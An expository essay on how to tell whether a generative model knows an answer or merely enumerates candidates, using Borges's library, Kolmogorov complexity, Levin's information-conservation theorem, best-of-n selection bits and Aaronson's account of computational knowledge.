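# When a generative model knows something and when it only enumerates it

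## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

A generative model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to possible outputs and produces outputs by sampling from them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, and other models produce images, music or protein designs. People are often right when they say, as they tend to, that a model knew the correct answer it gave. But a program can also give a correct answer because it outputs every possible answer, because a person put the answer in the instructions, or because a person discarded a thousand wrong answers before keeping the right one. Computer scientists, philosophers, courts and safety researchers have had to tell these cases apart.

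### The total library

The extreme case is older than computers. In 1939 the Argentine writer and librarian Jorge Luis Borges published "The Total Library", an essay about a collection that holds every possible book. History of Information's *Borges Imagines an All-Encompassing Archive or "Universal Library"* reproduces his partial list of its contents, which includes a detailed history of the future, the proof of Fermat's theorem, the complete catalogue of the library and a proof that the catalogue is inaccurate. Two years later Borges turned the idea into a story, "The Library of Babel", in which each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters per line and an alphabet of 25 symbols. That makes 1,312,000 characters per book and 25 to the power of 1,312,000 different books, nearly all of them gibberish.

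Nobody could learn anything from this library, because finding a particular book takes about as much information as writing it. In *The Unimagined*, the mathematician William Bloch (2005) tried to design a catalogue for the library. Each entry should give the room where a book stands, but there are so many rooms that a room number, written in the library's own 25 symbols, fills all but two of the characters in a book. Titles and excerpts don't identify a book either, since vast numbers of books share any given one. Bloch concludes that "The Library is its own Catalogue", because for most books the only possible description is the book itself. A reader who wants a particular text therefore needs that text, or something about as long, before looking for it.

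The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine (1987), in *Quiddities*, made the library absurd by shrinking it, and Inframethodology's *The Artifice of Babel* follows his steps. Once the books are respelled in dots and dashes, the volumes can be shortened without losing anything, because some other volume always continues where one ends. At seventeen characters per volume, 131,072 volumes are enough. Further shortening leaves two volumes, one containing a dot and the other a dash, which can spell out every truth if repeated enough. Nobody would say that a dot and a dash contain *Hamlet*, because all the work of writing the play now lies in choosing their order.

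*One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017) makes the same point with Borges's library of every book, which holds "essentially no information at all" and is much easier to describe than one typical volume. One sentence is enough to describe the library, while identifying a single volume takes about 6.1 million yes/no answers.

An enumerator is a procedure that lists every candidate in some fixed order, or samples them all evenly without favoring the right ones. An enumerator would print the total library. Even a readable book from that library would be no help, because the library also contains equally readable false versions. Isaac Wink, a data librarian at the University of Kentucky, makes this point in his January 2024 essay *The Truth Is in There* and extends it to ChatGPT, whose outputs, in his view, nobody has checked against the world either. The comparison is only partly fair.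 As Wink grants, ChatGPT's outputs are predictions from an enormous body of human writing. Many of the people who wrote it had checked something first, and what they found can affect the model's probabilities.

### How a generative model produces text

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". Sampling means drawing one token at random according to these probabilities. The program adds the token to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. If it draws "all", the probability that "the" comes next is .77.

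A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the same example, a temperature of 0.1 raises "all" to .95, while a temperature of 100 gives each of the four words .25. The model is then an enumerator, although nothing inside it has changed. Anything a generative model offers beyond the total library comes from its uneven probabilities.

That unevenness comes from the weights, the numbers in the model that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token in a huge collection of text more probable. Instruction tuning does the same with example requests and good responses to them. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and training pushes the model toward the preferred one. Fine-tuning means any further training of a pretrained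 model.

A prompt is text that a user supplies. It changes the context from which the model computes its probabilities, without changing the weights. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" becomes likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin" does. A filter accepts some outputs and rejects others, and it changes neither the weights nor the probabilities. Test suites for software and proof checkers are filters, and so is a person who keeps one picture out of ten. Fine-tuning, prompting and filtering can all make right answers turn up more often, so someone who sees only the final output cannot easily tell which of them was used.

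*The Infinite Index* (2022) describes a generative model as an index and search engine for the Library of Babel: a user enters a short phrase and the model returns a matching document. This is consistent with Bloch's result that no usable catalogue can exist, because short addresses are scarce and the model assigns them to the sort of texts people write, leaving long addresses for gibberish.

### Bits and description lengths

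A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty bits single out one object among about a million, which is why the game Twenty Questions works.

The codelength of an output is the number of bits needed to encode it using a model's probabilities. It equals minus log2 of the output's probability. In the example above, "all the" has a probability of .44 times .77, or about .34, so its codelength is about 1.6 bits. If each word were drawn from four equally likely words, the codelength would be 4 bits. A method called arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to produce a compressed file of almost exactly this length. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that training a model to predict the next token is therefore the same as training it to compress. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026)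 reports that the common program GZIP compresses most text to about a third of its original size, while language models compress familiar material such as Wikipedia to about a tenth. Language models can produce the smaller file because their weights already hold a lot of information about such text.

Kolmogorov complexity is defined without reference to any particular model. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Bloch mentions a book that repeats the letters MCV from beginning to end. A one-line program prints it, so its complexity is tiny. A line of random keystrokes almost certainly has no program much shorter than the line itself. The first million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program computes them, so their complexity is small.

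Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), measures how short a program for x can be if it can also read y. If x is the random line and y is a copy of it, K(x|y) is only a few bits, enough for "copy the input". If y is an unrelated random line, it doesn't help, and the complexity is about the same as without it. A copy of the digits of pi saves little, because the program that generates them is already short.

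No program can compute K(x) in general, so researchers use upper bounds instead. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a language model's codelength, since K(x|c), where c is the prompt, is at most the codelength plus a constant. That constant is small only if the reference machine already contains the model, so a short codelength can depend on a very large file of weights that it doesn't include. K(x) also ignores computing time, so it can be low even if the shortest program takes a century to run.

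### Where the information in an output comes from

The information that makes an output correct can come from four places: the model's weights, the prompt, later training, and selection by a filter or a search. The random numbers used in sampling determine details that nobody specified, but they carry no information about which answer is right. A correct output drawn by chance is of no use until something identifies it.

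When people say a model knows something, they usually mean that its pretrained weights contain that knowledge. The sign of this is that the model is likely to give the right answer to a neutral question.

Computational Complexity's *Total Pixel Space* (2025) puts the number of possible 100-word prompts, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, at 10^400. Such a prompt therefore carries at most about 1,300 bits, while an uncompressed image of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes about 25 million. A short prompt cannot contain all the information in the image, though it may well contain the idea for it.

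Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, measured this by computing the codelength of a text with and without the human's input and dividing the saving by the codelength without it. The resulting share was highest when a model polished a complete human text, and it fell when the human gave only a summary, then only a title, then only a subject. Human judges who compared 1,500 pairs of cases agreed with the measure about 96 percent of the time, though the researchers had left out close cases.

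*The Value of a Prompt* (Pass, 2026) describes an extreme version of this case, in which the prompt contains a long random string and the model repeats it. Nearly every bit of the output came from the prompt. Counting bits this way would rate the prompt highly for supplying meaningless noise, so someone first has to specify which part of an output matters.

A few bits can matter a great deal if they are the right ones. Rinberg and colleagues let a weak model, Claude Haiku, ask a strong one, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about each problem, so that exactly ten bits passed between them. Haiku then solved 23.3 percent of the grade-school mathematics problems that it had previously failed and Opus could solve. But Haiku still solved 19.1 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement came from the extra thinking rather than from Opus.

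Further training can bring out an ability that a model already has, which is called elicitation, or add one that it lacks, which is called teaching. The two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a pretrained model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" but rambles when asked "What is the capital of France?" Fine-tuning it on questions and answers about cooking might stop the rambling. That would be elicitation, because the data contains no capitals. Fine-tuning it on a table of capitals would be teaching, at least for any capitals the model didn't already know.

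Selection is the easiest source of information to overlook, because the rejected outputs are usually discarded. Choosing one output among N supplies at most log2 N bits, called selection bits, so a choice among 1,024 supplies at most ten and a choice among a million about twenty. Each further bit requires twice as many candidates. An honest description of a result therefore includes the search budget, meaning the number of samples and the computing time spent before an output was accepted. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) points out that someone could in principle prove a theorem without studying any mathematics, by running through all possible proofs until a checker accepts one. This blind search would outlast any mathematician, so learning is valuable because of the time it saves.

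### One capital city, three ways

Suppose a person asks a model for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". The world has roughly 200 national capitals, so picking the right one takes log2 200, or about 7.6 bits, of information.

If the model outputs "Paris" on the first try, and would do so nearly every time, the weights supplied those bits. A single success is weak evidence of this, since a blind draw from the list succeeds once in 200, but first-try successes on ten more countries would settle it. If somebody fine-tuned the model on a table of capitals last week, the weights still supplied the bits, but the success doesn't show what the model had learned in pretraining.

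If the model instead produces 200 answers and a person who knows geography picks out the right one, that choice can supply all 7.6 bits. An enumerator that goes down the list of capitals always passes this test, and one that draws capitals uniformly at random passes it 63 percent of the time. The model may deserve credit for producing names of capitals, but the person deserves the credit for choosing Paris. Scores on standard tests can hide this difference. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@200 counts this performance as a full success.

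The prompt may already contain the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which the model can repeat without knowing any geography. A model that knew the answer would probably output the same word, so the repetition doesn't show whether the model knows it. Replacing Paris with Lyon in the prompt would be more informative.

How much credit a model deserves for an answer also depends on the baseline, the uninformed or reference source it is compared with. Someone who always guesses a country's most famous city will get the capital of France right and the capital of Australia wrong, so against that baseline the question about Australia is the better test. Whether any of this amounts to knowledge in the full sense depends on one's theory of knowledge, but every theory needs this comparison with a baseline.

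Three kinds of claim depend on whether a model knows something or only enumerates it. A capability claim says that a model can do some kind of task, such as repairing software, with the prompts, filter and search budget that a user would really have. A memorization claim says that the weights store specific training text. The usual evidence is extraction, which means getting the model to output that text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports extraction rates for *The Da Vinci Code* of 0.27 to 10.14 percent across fourteen models. A hazard claim says that access to a model lets people do serious harm that they could not have done with the baseline, which in practice is often a search engine and a good library.

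## Mathematical arguments from description length

### A short program for a long list

A program can print all strings of n bits (sequences of n zeros and ones) by counting through every n-digit binary number. The counting instructions are the same for every n, so only the number n makes the program longer, and it takes about log2 n bits to write. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) gives the same figure for describing the uniform distribution on n-bit strings, the distribution an enumerator samples from.

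Most of the strings on the list have no such short description, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n-k) programs shorter than n-k bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. Every string also has a program only slightly longer than itself, made up of the string and an instruction to print it. A string produced by n tosses of a fair coin therefore almost certainly has a complexity close to n (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*).

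For a book in Borges's library, n is about 6.1 million. That number has 23 binary digits, and the program for the whole library contains only those digits and its fixed instructions.

The short program doesn't help someone who wants one particular string, because they must also specify its position in the list. In numerical order, the string at position i is i written in binary, so the position and the string are the same n bits. If a short program produces the list in a different order, that program and the position together still describe the string, so a string with no description shorter than n bits must have a position that takes nearly n bits to write. A different order can give some strings short positions, but fewer than 2^k positions have under k binary digits, so each string moved up the list pushes another one down.

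This is why Bloch found no usable catalogue for the library. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) mentions an exception, in which the builders could put *Hamlet* on an altar and leave most other books on ordinary shelves. A generative model is like a library with many altars, and the mathematics below measures how much information went into choosing the books for them.

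### The information a model holds

Let θ stand for a model, including its weights and the program that runs them. The information that θ holds about a text x is

K(x) − K(x|θ),

which is the number of bits that a program for x saves by reading θ. It is zero if the model has nothing to do with x, and nearly all of K(x) if the weights contain a copy. Computer scientists call this quantity algorithmic mutual information. Grünwald and Vitányi use a slightly different version, in which the program reads the shortest description of θ instead of θ itself. Their version is symmetric, so that x holds as much information about θ as θ does about x. The two versions differ by at most a few dozen bits, even for a very large model.

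The codelength gives an upper bound on K(x|θ). A program that reads θ and prints x can consist of a fixed decoder, a prompt c, and the text x encoded with the model's probabilities after that prompt. Therefore

K(x|θ) ≤ K(c) + codelength of x after c + a constant,

and the model holds at least K(x) minus everything on the right-hand side.

Suppose someone generates a random 40-digit number, which amounts to 133 bits, puts it on a web page and never uses it again. A model trained on the page later produces the number with a probability of 1/8 after a prompt that takes 50 bits to describe. Picking out the number from the model's possible outputs takes another 3 bits, so the model holds at least 80 of the 133 bits, less the constant. If the prompt contained the number, the prompt alone would take 133 bits to describe, and repeating the number would not show that the model held any of them. The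 bound can be too low. A prompt that merely names the web page contains no information about the digits, so the model really holds closer to 130 bits.

Now let θ be an enumerator that samples all n-bit strings with equal probability. It gives every string a codelength of n bits, the same as printing the string without any model. However it is used, access to the enumerator can shorten a string's description by at most the length of the enumerator's own program, about log2 n bits, because anyone without it can write out that program first. Those bits specify the string's length, so if the length is already known, the enumerator saves at most a constant number of bits.

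### Why processing cannot add information

Someone might still hope to get more out of an enumerator by running a second program over its output. In 1974 the mathematician Leonid Levin stated a theorem that limits what this can achieve. Suppose a program q turns a into b. Then, up to a constant,

information b holds about x ≤ information a holds about x + K(q).

The proof is short. Someone who has a can run q to get b, and then run the shortest program that prints x with the help of b. So K(x|a) is at most K(x|b) + K(q), and subtracting both sides from K(x) gives the theorem. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a 1984 article, sums up the idea: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!" Levin also published versions of the theorem for infinite sequences, but without proofs.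 Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, finally published a proof of the one that covers random processing.

A program that guesses at random can get around the theorem if it happens to produce a string with information about x. Grünwald and Vitányi show that the chance of gaining d bits this way is at most about 2^-d, so a gain of 30 bits happens at most about once in a billion tries.

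For a generative model, a is the training data, q is the training program and b is the weights. Apart from luck and the length of the program, the weights can hold no more information about x than the training data did. Fine-tuning can add at most as many bits as the fine-tuning data contains after the best possible compression. A similar limit applies to prompts, since Ebtekar and colleagues prove that prepending r bits to a program raises its information about a target by at most about r bits.

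Blind search through all possible proofs is consistent with the theorem. An enumerator and a short checking program will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but together with the statement they make up a short program that prints the proof, so the proof already had low complexity. Finding it adds almost nothing to description length, which ignores the computing time that makes proofs hard to find. No short program reproduces the verdicts of a laboratory test or a human reader, so filtering candidates with either one can add information about the world that the candidates lacked.

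### Dividing the credit

Kolmogorov complexity is defined for one exact string, but most tasks have many acceptable answers. If the task is to write software that passes a set of tests, any program that passes them is acceptable. Let q0 be the probability that the baseline produces an output the filter accepts, and let q be the same probability for the model. Sampling until an output passes takes an average of 1/q0 draws from the baseline, or 1/q from the model.

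Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, calculated how much this kind of filtering changes a distribution. The rejected outputs lose all their probability, and every accepted output becomes 1/q times as likely as before. Selection therefore supplies log2(1/q) bits. If the same filter had worked on the baseline alone, it would have had to supply log2(1/q0) bits. The model accounts for the difference, which is log2(q/q0). The whole calculation is

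log2(1/q0) = log2(q/q0) + log2(1/q),

where the left side is the difficulty of the task for the baseline, and the right side adds the model's bits to the filter's. A model that does worse than the baseline gets a negative number.

This division is valid only if somebody fixes the filter before seeing the outputs. Otherwise they could declare whatever string turned up to be the target and credit the model with an improbable success.

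Suppose each draw succeeds with probability q0 = 2^-40 under the baseline and q = 2^-10 under the model. On average, the baseline would need about 1.1 trillion draws to succeed and the model would need 1,024. Of the 40 bits the task requires, the model supplies 30 and the filter supplies 10. With the baseline in place of the model, the filter would have to supply all 40.

The 30 bits include whatever the prompt contributed. Suppose the experimenter tried 4,096 prompts and used the best one. A prompt drawn at random from these has a 2^-12 chance of being the best one, so it leads to an acceptable output with a probability of at least 2^-12 times 2^-10, or 2^-22. The model therefore supplies at least 18 bits with a randomly drawn prompt, and the search for a prompt supplies at most 12. The search supplies fewer if some of the other prompts also work, and none if they all work equally well.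 Calculating its contribution requires the success rates of the discarded prompts.

| Stage | Chance of an acceptable output | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2^-40 | none |
| Model with a random prompt from the 4,096 | at least 2^-22 | at least 18 |
| Model with the best prompt | 2^-10 | at most 12 |
| After the filter | 1 | 10 |

A prompt can also carry information when nobody searched for it. A person who knows the answer may put half of it into the only prompt they write. One way to correct for this is to give the baseline the same prompt. If the prompt reveals the answer, q0 then rises along with q, and the model gets no credit for the hint.

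Often nobody knows q, and the only record is the number of attempts it took to succeed. Beirami and colleagues found an unbiased estimate of the filter's contribution in this case. If the first acceptable output is number M, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(M-1) nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. A success on the thousandth attempt gives 7.5 nats, or 10.8 bits, and a success on the first attempt gives zero. An estimate from a single run is typically off by a bit or two, and it will be too low if people report only their lucky runs.

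The ratio of probabilities is also connected to algorithmic mutual information through Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that averages the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if another predictor gives a text 2^d times the probability that Solomonoff induction gives it, then that predictor's code contains at least about d bits of information about the text. They describe this information as the extent to which the predictor "knew the answer" in advance.

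### The best of n

Many filters have no passing score and instead keep the highest-scoring of n outputs. This makes any given output at most n times as likely as it was in a single draw, so it supplies at most log2 n bits toward any target. On average it supplies fewer, and *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) briefly derives the average.

Give every output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has a probability of u^n. The derivative of u^n is n·u^(n-1), and this is the factor by which selection changes the probability of an output at percentile u. With n = 10, the very best outputs become ten times as likely and an average one becomes about a fiftieth as likely. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from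 another, is the average of the logarithm of this factor over the outputs that win. The average of ln u among winners is -1/n, so the divergence comes to

ln n − (n−1)/n nats.

For n = 1,024 this is 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits, compared with the 10 bits of log2 n.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs have the same score. Many researchers treated the formula as always exact until Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a filter that ranks 1 above 0. The divergence never exceeds one bit, however many samples one draws, because making 1 certain only doubles its probability. The formula also overestimates the divergence for real models when one answer dominates, because choosing among identical answers supplies no information. In a test with Google's language model Gemma, the formula's value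 was considerably too high for the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with about 20 samples, where the dominant answer was "Paris".

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to models with continuous outputs, such as many image generators. It also gives a family of related bounds that put increasing weight on the outputs that gain most from selection. As that weight increases, the bounds rise from the formula above to the full ln n.

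When selection happens in several rounds, the numbers of candidates multiply and their logarithms add. Suppose someone draws 32 groups of 32 samples, keeps the best of each group, and then keeps the best of those by the same score. The result is the best of 1,024 samples, or 10 bits, with 5 from each round. The divergence bounds can't be added like this. The bound for 32 samples is 3.6 bits, so two rounds would total 7.2, but the bound for 1,024 samples is 8.6, because the deduction of nearly one nat applies only once, however many rounds there are. Adding log2 n for each round therefore gives a safe upper limit. For a series of pass-or-fail filters, the sum is exact as long as each pass rate refers to the outputs that passed the earlier filters.

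Selection takes far fewer samples when it alternates with generation. Suppose a person writing a story with a model chooses between two continuations at ten points. They read only 20 passages, but their choices can supply up to ten bits. Supplying ten bits through a single choice among finished stories would take 1,024 stories. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally gives similar results with about a tenth as many samples. A user who steers a chatbot through a long conversation can therefore contribute a lot of information without writing any part of the answer.

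### Active information and the argument about evolution

The same ratio has been used in a dispute about evolution. William Dembski and Robert Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, named log2(q/q0) "active information". Their baseline is blind search, which samples all possibilities evenly. Dembski is a leading advocate of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer.

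Dembski and Marks pointed out that computer simulations of evolution succeed because their programmers supply active information. A well-known example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that turns random letters into the line "Methinks it is like a weasel". The rule that scores the candidates already contains this line, which takes about 133 bits to specify. In this and later papers, they argued that natural evolution also needs active information from outside, which they attributed to an intelligence.

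Critics such as the population geneticist Joe Felsenstein rejected that inference, although the arithmetic is sound. The ratio measures how much better a process does than blind search, but not what causes the improvement, which can be ordinary physics and chemistry. Organisms with similar genes usually have similar bodies, so a small change to a working organism is far more likely to succeed than a random arrangement of molecules.

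A toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues helps show where the inference fails. Each creature in a huge population has genes that compute a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day the creatures face one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. The first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11. If the population began with all possible functions in equal shares, every survivor's function now returns those three numbers unchanged. But about 288 quintillion functions remain, and for every other number they are split evenly among the 19 possible outputs. When a new number comes up on the fourth day, one creature in 19 survives, the same share as on the first day. Selection supplied 4.2 bits of information a day, all about numbers that had already come up.

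Ebtekar and colleagues argue that no realistic population starts with every function equally common. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that simple circuits can compute are more common from the start, and "return the same number" is one of them. Survivors therefore also do well on new numbers. Dembski and Marks were right that selection from a perfectly even start would not give a population any general ability, but they had no good reason to think that nature starts that way, or that only a designer could make the start uneven.

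The toy model also applies to an enumerator with a filter. The outputs that the filter accepts pass every test it used, but they do no better than chance on a new test. If a model's outputs also pass tests that played no part in selecting them, the filter alone cannot explain their success.

### What the numbers depend on

The definition of information rests on K(x), which no program can compute. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), a web notebook by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, contains a proof. Suppose a program could compute the complexity of any string. Then a second program, V, could go through all strings in order of length and print the first one whose complexity is greater than V's length. But V printed that string, so the string's complexity is at most V's length. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

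Using upper bounds on complexity instead can overstate how much information a model holds. An ordinary compression program needs about 3.3 million bits to store a million digits of pi, so a model that printed them would seem to hold that much information, although their complexity is small. This problem doesn't arise for strings produced by coin tosses or dice, because the counting argument shows that their complexity is almost certainly close to their length. It also doesn't arise for the ratio log2(q/q0), which depends only on two probabilities. However, an event with a probability of 2^-40 is too rare to measure by sampling, so q0 usually has to be calculated.

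K(x) also depends on the programming language. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of LISP and Java. Someone can write a translator in LISP that turns any Java program into a LISP program, so the shortest LISP program for a text is longer than the shortest Java program by at most a constant, which depends on the translator but not on the text. The same is true in the other direction. The constant may be many thousands of bits, which is negligible for a book of 6.1 million bits but makes a claim about 30 bits meaningless. Results about K(x) are therefore useful for long texts and for proving general limits, while claims about a few dozen bits need explicit probabilities.

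The constant can be larger still if the reference machine already contains relevant material. Ebtekar and colleagues list several ways to specify *Hamlet*. A person can give the full text, a compressed file or a command that downloads it, and for someone who has memorized the play, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. They propose stating what the observer already has, which they call the information vantage point, and counting only information beyond it. This turns the choice of a machine into the choice of a baseline, so the description length still depends on a choice, but the choice is explicit.

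The choice of baseline can change the conclusion about whether a model knows something. The model in the worked example succeeds with a probability of 2^-10, so it supplies 30 bits relative to blind search, which succeeds with a probability of 2^-40. If a person with a search engine would succeed with a probability of 2^-12, the model supplies only 2 bits relative to that baseline. Relative to an older model that succeeds with a probability of 2^-8, it supplies -2 bits. The filter contributes 10 bits in every case.

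Mathematics alone cannot determine which baseline is right. Even blind search is ambiguous, because it depends on how the possibilities are listed. A program that picks letters uniformly at random and one that picks dictionary words uniformly at random are both blind, but the second is far more likely to produce a sentence. The choice of baseline has to depend on the claim being tested. For a claim that a model is hazardous, an advantage of 30 bits over blind search may be no cause for alarm if a good library already supplies 29 of them.

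## Mathematical results on search, generation and proofs of knowledge

Description length ignores computing time, so it can count something as known when nobody has enough time to compute it. Suppose someone multiplies two secret 100-digit primes and publishes the product, N. A short program can find the primes by dividing N by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. The same program works for every N, so K(primes|N) is at most a constant. By this measure, anyone who has N already knows the primes, although the program might need about 10^100 divisions to find them.

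Proofs raise the same problem because blind search with a proof checker can also find them. A model that produced a difficult proof in a second would get almost no credit.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, connects this problem with the question of whether P equals NP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, such as Sudoku and finding a proof of a given length. If P equaled NP, a program could find any reasonably short proof in a reasonable time, and it would be less absurd to count derivable truths as known. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

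### Charging for time

In 1973 Levin described a search method that takes both program length and running time into account. In phase i of the search, it runs every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits, and passes whatever the program prints to a checker. Each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets. A whole phase takes at most about 2^i steps, as long as no program is the beginning of another.

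Suppose a 30-bit program prints an acceptable answer after 1,024 steps, including the check. It succeeds in phase 40, by which point the search has taken at most 2^41 steps, or about 2.2 trillion. The number 40 is the program's length plus the logarithm of its running time. Levin's complexity of x is the lowest such total for any program that prints x:

Kt(x) = minimum of |p| + log2(running time of p).

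Kt is therefore roughly the logarithm of the time that Levin's search takes. No other method is faster than this search by more than a constant factor, but that factor is about 2^n for a method that takes n bits to write down, so the search is rarely practical. Unlike K, Kt is computable in principle, because programs that run for too long can be ruled out.

In the factoring example, the running time of trial division could add about 332 bits, as many as it takes to write down one of the primes. A faster program would lower this time term even if nobody had discovered it yet, so known algorithms give only upper bounds on Kt.

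A model's contribution can now be stated as search time saved. Let Kt(x|θ) be the complexity when the program may also read the model θ. Each bit of the difference Kt(x) − Kt(x|θ) halves the search time. For a task with many acceptable answers, let q0 and q again be the success rates of the baseline and the model, and let t0 and t be the time each needs to produce and check one output. On average the baseline takes t0/q0 to succeed and the model takes t/q, so

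bits of search time saved = log2(q/q0) − log2(t/t0).

In the earlier example, the model supplied 30 bits relative to blind search. If each of the model's outputs takes 1,024 times as long as a blind guess, the model saves only 20 bits of search time, or a factor of about a million. This calculation leaves out training time, which matters if the model is used once but is mostly negligible when spread over a billion uses.

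Levin's theorem that processing cannot add information does not limit these savings. A computer that spends a year factoring numbers and stores the results in a table gains almost no information in the sense of K, since a short program can rebuild the table, but the table can save its next user a year. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute to *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* the related result that the best possible speedup on new tasks depends on how much algorithmic information those tasks share with past data. This is because if past data supplies d bits of the program that solves a new task, Levin's search has d fewer bits to find and runs about 2^d times as fast.

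### What it takes to know a prime

In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, or GIMPS (2024), has since announced 2^136,279,841 − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits. Aaronson asks what "known" means here. Mathematicians would accept a number of this form as a known prime if they had a proof, even if its digits wouldn't fit on Earth, so a prime can be known without anyone having printed its digits. But defining a number and proving it prime isn't enough to make it known. If it were, "the first prime larger than 2^43,112,609 − 1" would have broken the 2011 record immediately, since that number exists and a program that tests one number after another is certain to reach it.

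Aaronson answers that people know a number if they have a fast algorithm for producing it. One algorithm turns the exponent 43,112,609 into the digits of the prime in time proportional to the number of digits. Nobody has an algorithm for the next prime that is provably about as efficient. Primes of this size are about 30 million apart on average, so a search of a few tens of millions of numbers would very likely find the next one, but nobody has proved that it would. A proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Harald Cramér, which limits the gaps between primes, would make the next prime count as known. Requiring a proof seems too strict for generative models, since people measure their reliability by testing them. It is more sensible to require a fast method that nearly always works.

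The same idea helps with the philosophical problem of logical omniscience. Most formal theories of knowledge assume that someone who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them. Anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would then know Fermat's last theorem. Measuring knowledge by description length leads to the same mistake. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, for instance by computing 40² − 3², but far fewer can name the prime factors of 1,591, even though both answers contain the same fact. Aaronson explains that the two questions belong to different families, because people have a fast method for multiplying numbers but not for factoring them.

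A question can also belong to several families. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard as a case of "Is this large number composite?" but easy as a case of "Is this large number ending in 0 composite?" According to Aaronson, a person knows the answer if they have a fast method for some family and recognize that the question belongs to it. A tester can therefore learn more about a model that answers one question correctly by varying the question, first with other numbers ending in 0 and then with other endings.

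Aaronson doesn't think this solves the puzzle completely. Complexity theory is about how running times grow as problems get larger, but ordinary chess has a fixed board size. Computing perfect play takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10^60, so the theory doesn't strictly explain why someone who knows the rules can't play perfectly.

A fast method is different from a list of stored answers. In another of Aaronson's examples, a table stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits. Like Borges's library, the table would be finite but far too large to fit in the observable universe. A program that conversed equally well and was small enough to exist would have to work differently, and many philosophers have argued that it would need to represent concepts and have some ability to reason.

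A theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant connects compactness with success on new questions. Suppose a program comes from a set of 2^n possible programs and answers m randomly chosen yes/no questions correctly. If

m = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then, except with a probability of at most δ, the program will get no more than a share ε of further questions wrong. For n = 1,000, ε = 1 percent and δ = 0.1 percent, about 70,000 questions are enough. The reason is that a 1,000-bit program has no room to store 70,000 unrelated answers. The guarantee covers only new questions from the same source as the old ones. It is also of little use for large language models, whose weights take up many billions of bits, because it would require trillions of questions.

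### Who does the computing

Some philosophers, including John Searle, have argued that nearly any physical object computes anything, under a suitable interpretation. On this view, a waterfall plays chess if we number its possible starting states and then number its final states so that each start leads to the final state a chess program would have reached.

Aaronson replies that using the waterfall to choose a move would require one procedure to translate a chess position into a starting state and another to read a move from the final state. Any procedures that led to good moves would almost certainly have to work out those moves themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good program that doesn't use one and is about as fast and as small.

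Complexity theorists have a rule against this kind of cheating. They often compare two problems by asking whether a translator, given a machine that solves one, could solve the other. The comparison is meaningless if the translator can solve the second problem without the machine. They therefore allow only translators that are too weak to do so, such as programs with very little memory.

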